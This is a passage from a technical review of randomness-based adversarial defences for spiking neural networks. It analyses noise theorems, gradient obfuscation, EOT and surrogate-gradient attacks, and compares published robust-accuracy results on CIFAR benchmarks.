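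The result holds for any two starting points, including a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, so noise strong enough to guarantee that every attack died away would eventually erase the difference between the two animals as well. Liu, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that too much noise removes useful features. They therefore traced a network's hidden states on a clean CIFAR-10 image and its attacked version, and found that the difference grew much more slowly with moderate noise. They don't report whether the noise also reduced the difference between two clean images.

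The guarantee is also hard to transfer to random gates or dropout, because it covers noise in which one random number scales the whole hidden state at each moment. If each of n neurons has its own random number, the same method of proof gives a limit of L + σ²/2 − σ²/n (own calculation). With more than two neurons, this is worse than the limit without noise. Separate noise may still help in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

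Among the SNN defences, the random leak of RandHet-SNN comes closest to multiplicative noise, because it multiplies the old potential by a random factor. The average factor is 0.5, but the typical factor over many steps is about 0.45, so an old error fades slightly faster than with a fixed leak of 0.5 (own calculation). However, the neuron gives the remaining weight to its new input, so it also takes on new errors faster. If an attack shifts that input by a constant amount J, the error in the potential moves towards J. After four steps it reaches 0.94 J with the fixed leak and typically about 0.96 J with the random leak (own calculation, ignoring spikes).

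### Errors that shrink from layer to layer

Ding, Yu and colleagues support StoG with two theorems. Both compare the spikes on a clean image with those on an attacked one and assume that the gates open and close identically in the two runs.

Theorem 1 concerns the loss. It estimates the attack's effect by adding up, over all the changed spikes that get through the gates, how strongly each one affects the loss. The average of this estimate is at most

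Ω · T · Σᵢ pᵢ

where T is the number of time steps, pᵢ is the opening probability of gate i, and Ω is the greatest length that the gradient of the loss can have at one step. Lower opening probabilities give a lower limit, so Ding, Yu and colleagues conclude that closing gates improves robustness.

But this limit should be compared with the limit for a network without gates. The same proof, with every gate open and without its last simplification, gives a limit of Ω · T · √N for a layer of N neurons. For a layer of 10,000 neurons (an invented size) with eight time steps and opening probabilities of 0.5, the limit is 800 Ω without gates and 40,000 Ω with them. For this layer, the published limit is lower than the ungated one only if the average opening probability is under 1%, and StoG keeps every probability at 10% or above.

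The proof replaces the square root of the number of open gates with the number itself, which is valid but makes the limit much looser than necessary. Keeping the square root gives a limit of Ω · T · √(Σᵢ pᵢ), or about 566 Ω in the example (own calculation). Gates then do lower the limit, by a factor of √p.

Theorem 2 follows the number of spikes that differ between the two runs. From one layer to the next, it says, the average number grows by a factor of at most

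(ρ / θ²) · T · Σᵢ pᵢ

plus a constant whose size the paper doesn't give. The weights determine ρ, and θ is the threshold. Without gates, the factor is just ρ/θ², so the published theorem allows gates to make the error T · Σᵢ pᵢ times larger. With eight steps and StoG's minimum probability of 0.1, this extra factor is above 1 in any layer with more than one neuron. In the example it is 40,000. If ρ/θ² is 1, a single changed spike could become 1.6 billion changed spikes after two layers, although each layer has room for only 80,000.

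A better limit is easy to derive. A changed spike reaches the next layer only if its gate is open. If all gates have opening probability p, a fraction p of the changed spikes gets through on average, and the factor becomes

p · ρ / θ²

This version (own calculation) supports the intuition behind StoG, since gates that are open half the time halve the number of changed spikes at each layer.

The gates halve the effect of an attack, but they also halve the useful differences between clean images, so the attack is as large relative to those differences as before.

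Gates with p = 0.5 halve the average input, so the network has to double its weights to compensate. This quadruples ρ, which depends on the square of the weights, and makes the factor p · ρ/θ² twice as large as without gates (own calculation). A changed spike then arrives half as often but with twice the weight. Its average effect is the same as without gates, but its effect in any single run is less predictable.

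This may help explain why StoG worked best with RAT, which penalises large weights. A penalty that stops the weights from growing would preserve the damping, but also some of the loss of useful signal. Consistent with this, clean accuracy fell most with RAT. Ding, Yu and colleagues don't report how the weights changed, so this explanation is a guess.

Neither theorem can explain why Poisson coding resists attacks. Both theorems cover only changes in the incoming spikes, but an attack on a Poisson-coded image changes the gates' probabilities of opening.

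### Can a random classifier beat every fixed one?

These arguments concern particular mechanisms, but a more general line of theory compares random classifiers with deterministic ones regardless of how they work inside. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, a 2021 paper, points out that every deterministic classifier is a special case of a random one, since it gives one answer with probability 1. The best random classifier is therefore at least as good as the best deterministic one, but whether it can be better is an open question.

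*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem as a game in which a defender picks a classifier and an attacker then changes the images. The best attack moves images near the boundary between two classes just across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where those images land, which gives the attacker a new boundary to exploit. As in rock-paper-scissors, whatever fixed strategies the two sides choose, at least one side would do better by switching. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case.

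On CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 55% accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. These results date from 2020, so they don't cover later attacks.

The theorem depends on a penalty for the attacker, either for each image changed or for the distance moved. Suppose the penalty for changing an image is equivalent to 0.3 errors. Against a deterministic classifier, a successful change gains the attacker one error, which is more than the penalty. If the same change fools only a classifier that the mixture uses 25% of the time, it gains 0.25 errors on average, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker leaves the image alone.

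The usual tests of SNNs don't penalise the attacker for any perturbation within the budget. Under that condition, a short argument shows that, for two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as good as any given random one (own calculation). Suppose that an attacker can lower a random classifier's chance of calling a photograph of a cat "cat" to 55%, but no further. Under the worst attack, the classifier is wrong 45% of the time. A deterministic rule could instead say "cat" whenever the random classifier's chance of saying "cat" is above a fixed cut-off. An attack can fool this rule only if the cut-off is 55% or higher, which is true of 45% of all cut-offs between 0 and 100%. For every other image too, the share of cut-offs at which an attack succeeds equals the random classifier's error rate under the worst attack. Averaged over all cut-offs, the deterministic rules therefore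 make exactly as many errors as the random classifier, so at least one of them makes no more.

The argument doesn't directly extend to ten classes, and it doesn't provide a way to train such a rule as a network of ordinary size. So randomness could still be a practical way to build a robust classifier.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the randomness more directly, by drawing the random numbers once, keeping them for all images and taking a majority vote over the resulting fixed networks. The number of draws needed for the paper's guarantee grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, but it can still be large. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image can take up to 17 whole brightness levels. If every noisy run is right 60% of the time under any attack, a standard bound requires about 435,000 draws to be 99% sure that the vote withstands every attack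 on one image (own calculation). A much smaller vote might work in practice, but it would not have that guarantee.

Voting helps only on images that the random classifier gets right more than half the time. If an attack lowers that rate to 40% for an image, the vote will almost always be wrong, while a single random run will still be right 40% of the time.

A mixture can be much stronger than its members only if they fail on different attacks. Pinot and colleagues say their method is not based on noise injection, although a noisy network can be seen as an infinite mixture of slightly different networks. Noise alone doesn't make those networks fail on different attacks. In tests of RandHet-SNN, images that fooled the network under one draw of the leaks tended to fool it under others.

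### Noise in training and noise at test time

If noise helps by changing what the network learns, the trained network can run without the noise, and noisy gradients then can't explain why it resists an attack.

Lim and colleagues analysed this effect for their sequence-processing networks. With small noise, the average training loss is approximately the loss without noise plus a penalty. In the simplest case, with one hidden value h and noise of standard deviation σ, the formula is

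average loss ≈ L(h) + (σ²/2) · L″(h)

The second derivative L″ measures how sharply the loss curves. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the average loss if the loss is h², but 0.9 if it is 10h². Training therefore favours networks whose loss changes gently when their internal state changes. In a full network, this penalty also depends on how much each step magnifies differences from earlier steps. Lim and colleagues prove that less magnification raises a lower bound on the margin, the distance an input can move before the answer changes.

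They tested this on handwritten digits that the network read one pixel at a time. The attack was FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.1, and because FGSM takes only one step, this is a lenient test. The deterministic network scored 58.9%, while networks trained with noise scored 79.6% at a lower noise level and 86.8% at a higher one. Accuracy on clean digits was almost unchanged.

The theory doesn't cover SNNs directly, because it requires smooth functions and small noise. Lim and colleagues note that even the ReLU, a common activation function with a single kink, breaks the first condition. A spike function also breaks it, because it has a jump. TGO's noise level of 0.63 is not small relative to its threshold of 1.

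Liu, Xiao and colleagues measured the two uses of noise separately, but not under attack. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of their non-spiking network with dropout-style noise. The corrupted images have defects such as blur and fog.

| Images | No noise | Noise in training only | Noise in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.63% | 83.60% | 84.55% |
| Mildly corrupted | 75.89% | 77.02% | 79.07% |
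| Severely corrupted | 53.02% | 53.81% | 55.99% |

Training with noise accounts for two thirds of the gain on clean images, while most of the gain on corrupted images comes from keeping the noise on at test time. With test-time noise, the network averages the outputs of several runs. Averaging often improves accuracy by itself, so it may account for part of that gain.

None of the three groups (Ma and colleagues; Wang, Zhang and colleagues; Ding, Yu and colleagues) reports such a comparison for SNNs under attack, so their results can't show whether an SNN could keep its added robustness with the randomness switched off.

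## How can randomness defeat an attack without making the network safer?

Gradient obfuscation makes attacks such as PGD fail even though the network would still misclassify many images within the perturbation budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the network has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the network or its input is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large as they pass back through a very deep computation.

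In an SNN with a random defence, the gradients are both shattered, because of the spike function, and stochastic.

### The random defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers reported white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of them completely and one partly.

One of the broken defences, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), closely resembles random gates. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for non-spiking networks that have already been trained. In each layer, SAP repeatedly picks a neuron at random, favouring those with large outputs. It then zeroes the neurons it never picked and scales up the others to keep the average output unchanged. Spikes are all the same size, so SAP in an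 SNN would amount to random gates with one shared opening probability, plus the rescaling.

On CIFAR-10, SAP lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. Dhillon and colleagues then ran a four-step attack with a budget of 4/255, averaging the gradient over 10 draws at each step. This cut the plain network's accuracy to 31.0% and the SAP network's to 76.7%. But the SAP network's accuracy was only 50.8% on attack images made on the plain network, so an attacker who ignored the defence did much better than one who took it into account. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to noisy gradients, so the 76.7% mostly reflected a weak attack.

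Athalye and colleagues also used 10 draws per step but took far more steps, and they fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. SAP's accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 (just under 4/255) and to 0% at 8/255. Accuracy at 8/255 was still below 10% when they counted an image as misclassified only if the network got it wrong in all 10 runs.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0% with an attack over many random draws, which the defence's designers had dismissed as computationally impossible. They argue that a defence does not increase robustness if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

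Later defences repeated the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it. Randomized smoothing has such a reason, because its proof of robustness depends on the noise.

### Averaging over the draws

Athalye and colleagues attacked the random defences with expectation over transformation (EOT). Let r stand for all the random numbers in one run of the network. The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m runs with fresh random numbers:

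∇ₓ E[L(x, y; r)] = E[∇ₓ L(x, y; r)] ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(x, y; rⱼ)

PGD then uses the signs of this average instead of the signs from a single run. Suppose that the gradient for one pixel value has a mean of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5 (invented values). Averaging over m draws divides the noise by √m, which makes the sign more reliable (own calculation):

| Draws per step | Noise left in the average | Sign is right |
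|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% |

Gradients in a real random SNN may be less noisy than this. In RandHet-SNN, the network with random leaks, gradients from two random draws had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. If the signal were equally strong in every pixel value, the gradient from one draw would have the right sign at about 74% of pixel values, and averaging ten draws would raise that to about 98% (own calculation).

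Even without EOT, a long attack averages over the noise, because each step uses a new draw. In the example with 58% correct signs, a pixel value moves randomly but drifts in the right direction. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2 levels, it ends up on average 3.8 levels in the right direction from its original value. With steps of a quarter of a level, the average is 7.3, but reaching it takes about 200 steps (own calculation). In a seven-step attack with the common step size of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, the pixel moves less than 3 levels on average. Noisy gradients therefore weaken short attacks the most, and short attacks are standard in SNN papers.

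Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that long attacks can succeed without EOT. They repeated published attacks on five defences using only one random draw per step and, in most cases, more or smaller steps. Every attack still succeeded on at least 96% of images. SAP, which had survived the original tests largely because the attack was too short, failed completely against an attack of 500 steps with one draw each.

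EOT did help against stronger randomness. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet photographs and ran targeted attacks that each computed 1,000 gradients per image. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged gradients over 10 noise draws at each step, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

### Noisy loss values

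Some attacks also use the value of the loss. Auto-PGD checks its progress at intervals and halves its step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if its best loss has stopped improving. It then returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

In a random network, the loss can rise or fall by chance. Suppose each step truly raises the loss by 0.05, but a single run measures the loss with noise of standard deviation 0.5 (invented values). The measured loss then rises in only 53% of steps, so Auto-PGD keeps halving its step size although the attack is making progress. Averaging each measurement over 100 draws raises the share to 76%, just above what Auto-PGD needs to keep its step size (own calculation). The image with the highest measured loss may also rank first only because of one lucky draw. An attacker should therefore average the loss as well as the gradient.

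Noise also affects the count of successful attacks. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that evaluations of random defences typically average over about 10 to 30 draws, and warns that an attack's success needs confirming with enough draws to estimate the network's average output accurately. With too few draws, chance errors can be counted as successful attacks, which makes the defence look worse than it is.

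However, an attacker may need only one such error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. A deterministic network would give the same answer every time, but a random network that classifies the attacked image correctly in 95% of runs has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 tries (own calculation).

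### When the surrogate gradient is wrong

EOT corrects only random errors. In an SNN, every gradient in the average depends on a surrogate for the spike function, and a bad surrogate introduces a systematic error. Suppose the surrogate changes the mean in the earlier example from 1 to −0.5. Averaging more draws then makes the attacker more likely to get the wrong sign. A single draw has the right sign 46% of the time, but the average of 100 draws has it only 16% of the time (own calculation).

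In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a surrogate can fail. A sharp, narrow curve is close to the true spike function, but its slope is almost zero for most neurons, so the gradient vanishes. A wide, flat curve lets more of the gradient through, but that gradient may not match how the loss really changes. They also point out that a surrogate that helped to optimise the weights in training is not necessarily a good choice for changing pixels.

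Even networks without random parts at test time can look robust for this reason. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) studied SNNs whose training sends error signals back through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights. Attacks that used the same random matrices worked poorly. Lin and Sengupta then copied the trained weights into an identical network and computed its gradients by ordinary backpropagation. This produced much stronger attacks, although only the gradient calculation had changed.

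### Better surrogates for the attacker

Rate-based attacks, such as the rate gradient approximation of Bu and colleagues, use average firing rates and so avoid some of the errors that build up over time steps. HART, a later attack, combines rate and timing information.

An attacker can also try many surrogates. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) vary the width and shape of the curve, run the attack separately with each version and count it as successful if any version fools the network. They warn that the common practice of reusing the training surrogate can give a false sense of security. The ensemble still needs at least one version to succeed on each image, and they may all fail. If the network is random, the extra attempts also give it more chances to err by chance, so the attacker should confirm each success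 with fresh random draws.

The potential-dependent surrogate of Lun and colleagues fits the curve to the network under attack. It starts from the question of how often a random change of typical size would flip a neuron's spike. The answer is approximately a bell curve whose width is the standard deviation σ of the membrane potentials:

∂S/∂V ≈ 1/(√(2π) · σ) · exp(−(V − θ − b)² / (2σ²))

Without the shift b, this formula matches the density of Gaussian noise in a noisy LIF neuron, but the attacker measures σ from the potentials instead of choosing a noise level. Most potentials lie below the threshold, so a curve centred on the threshold would favour neurons that are about to start firing over those that could stop. Lun and colleagues balance the two groups by shifting the curve right by b = 0.5σ.

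Rate gradients and the potential-dependent surrogate can look better in short attacks than in long ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared them over 100 steps in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025). On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, Auto-PGD succeeded on 64% of images with rate gradients, 69% with the potential-dependent surrogate and 75% with the ordinary surrogate. The original papers had reported the opposite ranking after 10 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer methods may have raised the loss faster at first without being stronger in the end.

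### How the adaptive-sharpness attack works

Wang and colleagues developed a surrogate that adjusts its sharpness separately for each image, neuron and time step. Its default form is the arctangent surrogate:

∂S/∂V ≈ (α/2) / (1 + (π · α · u / 2)²), where u = V − θ

A higher sharpness α makes the curve taller and narrower. Wang and colleagues measure how far the gradient has vanished by the share of the curve's total area that lies within a distance |u| of the threshold, where |u| is the neuron's own distance from it. The share is near 0 when the neuron is close to the centre of the curve and approaches 1 as the neuron moves far enough away to pass on very little gradient.

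The attack makes each curve as sharp as possible while keeping this share, on average, below a chosen limit. At every step, it updates a running average M of the neuron's distance from the threshold and a running average D of how much that distance varies. It then sets

α = ω / (M + γ · D)

The constant ω depends on the chosen limit, and the attacker searches for the value that gives the strongest attack. The term γ · D slightly widens the curve for neurons whose potential varies a lot.

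For a limit of 0.87, ω is about 3.07. If we ignore D, a neuron typically 0.05 from its threshold gets a sharpness of 61, and one typically 0.5 away gets 6.1. At a distance of 0.5, the wider curve (sharpness 6.1) has a slope of about 0.13, and the sharper curve has a slope of only 0.013 (own calculation). The sharper curve would almost remove the second neuron from the gradient, so a single fixed sharpness can't suit both neurons.

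Wang and colleagues found that PGD and Auto-PGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps even with this surrogate, so they also changed how the attack updates the image. Their version, SA-PGD, keeps a running total of past gradients for each pixel value and divides it by a measure of their usual size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the total stays small and the pixel value hardly moves, whereas PGD would move it a full step each time. SA-PGD also limits how far any pixel value can move in one step.

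Together, the two changes raised the attack's success rate on the same CIFAR-10 network from 75% to 88%. That network has no random parts, so the earlier attack had missed many harmful images because of surrogate errors alone. For Poisson coding, Wang and colleagues combined the surrogate with EOT and kept the sharpness fixed while averaging over the random draws.

### Five warning signs and what they miss

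SNN researchers have adopted Athalye and colleagues' five signs of obfuscated gradients as a checklist. For example, *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Zhang, Hu and Min, 2025) includes a check for gradient obfuscation in its tests of a new training method. Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not cover every case.

A poor gradient can easily pass all five. Suppose the loss is linear, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image matter equally, and the attacker gets each sign right 58% of the time. One step then raises the loss only 16% as much as the correct signs would (own calculation). The table shows why such a gradient can fail to trigger any of the warnings.

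| Warning sign | Why a poor gradient may not trigger it |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Extra steps average out some of the noise, so PGD still beats FGSM |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Black-box images made with the same surrogate have the same flaw, and often lose strength on a new network |
| An attack with no budget fails on some images | With unlimited changes, even a weak attack eventually succeeds |
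| Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses | The best of 100,000 random changes achieves only about 8% of the possible increase (own calculation) |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The weak attack's effect still grows with the budget |

The second sign is more useful if the black-box attack gets its information from elsewhere. It would have exposed SAP, because images made on the plain network fooled SAP more often than the white-box attack did. It also exposed thermometer encoding, another of the 2018 defences, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but images made on another network lowered it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then reduced it to 30% with a better white-box attack. Square, an attack that uses no gradients, can also reveal a bad surrogate, as it did for the adversarially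 trained SEW-ResNet.

Evaluators can also separate the two sources of error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) advises fixing all the random numbers first and checking that the attack succeeds. If it fails on the fixed network, the attack probably has a fault, which in an SNN could be the surrogate. Once the attack works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls.

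Lucas and colleagues fixed the random numbers in three non-spiking defences to test how much the randomness contributed. Two defences stayed about as robust as before. One was randomized smoothing with several noisy copies of the image, and the other cleans images with an energy-based model. The robustness of the third, DiffPure, which removes added noise with an image-generating model, fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between just three noise patterns brought it back to 88%. An attacker could easily average over three patterns, so much of the difference probably arose because changing gradients disrupted the attack.

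### When a network learns to ignore its own noise

Networks with random defences are usually trained with the randomness switched on, because accuracy would otherwise suffer. Gao and colleagues found that this training weakens the defence because the network becomes invariant to the randomness, meaning it gives the same answer whatever the random draw. A perfectly invariant network would behave as if the randomness weren't there, under attack as well as on clean images.

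They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts numbers into two classes. The classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift any number by 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary to allow for the shift in the mean. The first two columns of figures come from Gao and colleagues, and the last was calculated for this report.

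| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random defence | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random defence, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Robust accuracy in the usual sense, shown in the last column, never changes. The random defence seems to help, and retraining and voting seem to undo the benefit, because the attack success rate counts only answers that were correct before the attack. The defence makes the classifier wrong more often before the attack, which leaves fewer correct answers for the attacker to overturn, so lost accuracy can look like robustness. The exact tie in robust accuracy depends on the chosen attack strength.

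Gao and colleagues saw the same trade-off in image classifiers. One defence applied up to six random transformations to each photograph. Training on transformed photographs raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost always failed against a network that had not been trained to handle the noise, but succeeded much more often against one that had. The success rates again exclude images for which the attack's goal was already met before the attack.

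In earlier work, Dhillon and colleagues trained networks with dropout and left it on during attacks, but these networks were no more robust than the plain one. They suspected that dropout training teaches a network to respond similarly whichever units are missing. StoG's gates also stay active throughout training, so an SNN could likewise learn to ignore them.

The finding may not fully apply to SNNs, because Gao and colleagues studied random changes to the input of non-spiking networks. Training with noise can also make a network generally less sensitive to small changes, which would be a real gain in robustness. A long attack that averages over the random draws and uses a good surrogate can help distinguish this gain from randomness that only hinders the attack, because a real gain should remain under such an attack.

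## How much protection is left when the attack averages over the randomness?

Researchers have tested two defences, random gates and Gaussian noise on the image, for each attacking the same random SNN with and without averaging over random draws (EOT). Averaging removed between a sixth and almost half of the accuracy that the randomness had added. No published test has used enough draws to show where the decline stops.

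### The published results

The table shows robust accuracy. "No randomness" is the same kind of network without the random part. A dash means there is no single-draw result for an otherwise identical attack.

| Defence | Data and network | Budget | Steps | Draws per step | No randomness | One draw | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoG, plain training | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 4/255 | 10 | 10 | 2.11% | 19.33% | 11.56% |
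| StoG + AT | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 4/255 | 10 | 10 | 51.33% | – | 62.14% |
| StoG + RAT | CIFAR-10, WRN-16 | 4/255 | 10 | 10 | 59.73% | – | 59.61% |
| RSC, variance 0.1 | CIFAR-10, VGG-5 | 8/255 | 7 | Not stated | 0.03% | 37.28% | 28.72% |
| RSC, variance 0.5 | CIFAR-10, VGG-5 | 8/255 | 7 | Not stated | 0.03% | 58.94% | 48.93% |
| RSC, variance 0.1 | CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 8/255 | 7 | Not stated | 0.22% | 24.35% | 18.95% |
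| TGO + AT | CIFAR-100, WRN-16 | 8/255 | 40 | 3 | 3.62% | – | 7.53% |
| Poisson coding + AT | CIFAR-10, SEW-ResNet-19 | 8/255 | 50 | 10 | 11.56% | – | 36.40% |

The rows are not comparable because their budgets and attacks differ. The budget alone has a large effect. AT without gates scored 51.33% in the StoG test at 4/255, but only 23.37% under seven-step PGD at 8/255. StoG and TGO were tested with Auto-PGD, RSC with ordinary PGD, and Poisson coding with a newer attack. For RSC, the steps and budget are the paper's defaults.

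The attacks use few gradients compared with those in other research on random defences. Ten steps with ten draws per step use 100 gradients per image, and 40 steps with three draws per step use 120. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 gradients per image in their targeted attacks on noisy non-spiking networks.

### Random gates

Ding, Yu and colleagues attacked a StoG network using one random draw of the gates per step, then repeated the attack using ten. The gates raised accuracy by 17.2 points against the one-draw attack and by 9.5 points against the ten-draw attack. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class, the gain fell from 21.3 points with one draw to 13.5 with ten.

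Two measurements are not enough to predict how accuracy would change with more draws. If another tenfold increase lowered accuracy by the same 7.8 points again, 100 draws would leave 3.8%, barely above the 2.1% without gates (own calculation). But ten draws may already have removed most of the noise, and then accuracy would hardly fall further.

The same ten-draw attack on other networks gave the following accuracies, without gates and then with them:

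| Training | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | CIFAR-10, WRN-16 | CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | CIFAR-100, WRN-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.11% → 11.58% | 0.09% → 3.35% | 1.04% → 9.20% | 0.25% → 6.19% |
| AT | 51.33% → 62.14% | 56.40% → 62.71% | 26.18% → 38.33% | 31.34% → 36.60% |
| RAT | 55.88% → 60.21% | 59.73% → 59.61% | 33.41% → 39.13% | 34.73% → 34.60% |

Gates added 5 to 12 points to AT on all four networks. With RAT, they added 4 to 6 points on VGG-11 and nothing on WRN-16.

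Under the single-draw attack at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 VGG-11 network showed the opposite pattern, with a gain of 11.5 points for RAT and 4.4 for AT. Part of the large gain with RAT may therefore have come from poor gradients, although the two tests also differ in budget and attack type.

Ding, Yu and colleagues repeated the ten-draw attacks with rate-based gradients. These attacks were weaker on every network, so they don't lower any of the accuracies in the table.

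They also ran PGD with ten draws and increasing numbers of steps on the networks with plain training. They report that accuracy levelled off after 40 steps, with no clear gradient obfuscation. But the longest attack they plotted was 40 steps, so the plot doesn't show whether accuracy stays level with more.

Two further sets of EOT results are hard to use because the published charts show the same 24 accuracies for both, to two decimal places, so at least one set must be a mistake. One set covers white-box attacks that limit the L2 length of the change, and the other covers black-box attacks prepared on a separately trained SNN.

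Ding, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not studied SNN-specific gradient attacks well, and call for tests with large numbers of random draws.

### Noise on the image

Wu and colleagues report that averaging lowered the accuracy of their RSC networks by 5 to 10 points. The networks kept about four fifths of their single-draw accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that RSC can still defend against EOT attacks.

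RAT is a more demanding baseline for RSC than direct coding, which makes RSC look very strong because the directly coded network has no defence. Wu and colleagues list a RAT network with the same VGG-5 architecture that reached 21.16% accuracy under seven-step PGD. RSC with variance 0.1 leads it by 16 points against the single-draw attack, but by less than 8 when the attacker averages. The RAT network has higher clean accuracy, at 90.74% against 80.29% for RSC.

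At variance 0.5, RSC's lead over RAT is still almost 28 points after averaging. This is the largest remaining advantage for any of these defences, but it was measured with an attack of only seven steps and an unknown number of draws. With noise this strong, a few draws would leave a lot of randomness in the gradient.

Wu and colleagues also checked for the five warning signs of gradient obfuscation and found none. A noisy gradient can pass those checks, so we can't tell from them whether a longer attack would do better.

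The CIFAR-100 results are also inconsistent. At variance 0.5, clean accuracy is 56.25% in the EOT comparison but 51.30% in the main results. Accuracy under ordinary PGD is 33.96% in both, so the 56.25% figure is probably a copying error.

### Noisy neurons

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested TGO with three draws per step on CIFAR-100. They compared it with sparsity regularisation (SR), a training penalty that pushes most of the input gradient towards zero and involves no randomness. All three networks used adversarial training and the WRN-16 architecture.

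| Auto-PGD steps | AT | AT + SR | AT + TGO, three draws | Lead of TGO over SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.34% | 14.48% | 18.93% | 4.45 points |
| 10 | 6.85% | 12.78% | 14.32% | 1.54 points |
| 20 | 4.34% | 8.83% | 9.71% | 0.88 points |
| 40 | 3.62% | 7.20% | 7.53% | 0.33 points |

After 40 attack steps, TGO correctly classifies 33 more images out of 10,000 than SR. Under a second attack, which tries several wrong classes for each image, the difference is 7 images (7.40% accuracy for TGO and 7.33% for SR). TGO was still losing accuracy faster than SR between steps 20 and 40, so a longer attack could well put SR ahead.

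Under ordinary forty-step PGD without averaging, TGO scored 12.91% and SR 9.78%, a lead of about three points. That lead almost disappeared under the stronger attacks. It is unclear how much of this is due to averaging, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same attacks on TGO with only one random draw.

Under an EOT attack, TGO still has about twice the accuracy of AT alone. But SR is nearly as accurate without randomness, and part of TGO's gain may come from its penalty on potentials near the threshold. The paper tested the penalty and the noise separately, but not under an EOT attack, so we don't know how much the noise helps once an attacker averages over it.

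### Stronger attacks on networks without randomness

Averaging doesn't correct errors in the surrogate gradient. In a 2026 paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Wang, Zhao and colleagues showed how large those errors can be by attacking adversarially trained SNNs with their adaptive-sharpness surrogate and improved update rule, SA-PGD.

The table compares the new attack with Auto-PGD using the surrogate from training. Each cell shows the success rate of Auto-PGD, then that of the new attack. Both took 100 steps with a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. CIFAR10-DVS consists of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images.

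| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 75.38% → 88.44% | 88.22% → 93.19% | 36.10% → 49.10% |
| RAT | 70.81% → 86.44% | 83.33% → 89.64% | 35.20% → 44.60% |
| AT + SR | 60.82% → 77.00% | 82.84% → 87.68% | 36.30% → 43.60% |
| TRADES | 66.27% → 79.56% | 84.27% → 89.22% | 34.20% → 36.80% |

The success rates appear to count every image the network misclassifies under attack, including those it got wrong without the attack. On CIFAR10-DVS, the success rates and clean accuracies are all multiples of 0.1%, as they would be if both were percentages of the same 1,000 test recordings. Robust accuracy would then be 100% minus the success rate. On that basis, the new attack lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24.6% to 11.6% for AT and from 29.2% to 13.6% for RAT.

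Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the robustness of current SNNs "has been significantly overestimated". Their most extreme example is a network of parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn a separate threshold for each time step. Auto-PGD with the ordinary surrogate reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 21.5%, and the new attack reduced it to 1.4%. The network has no random parts, so EOT would not have exposed the problem.

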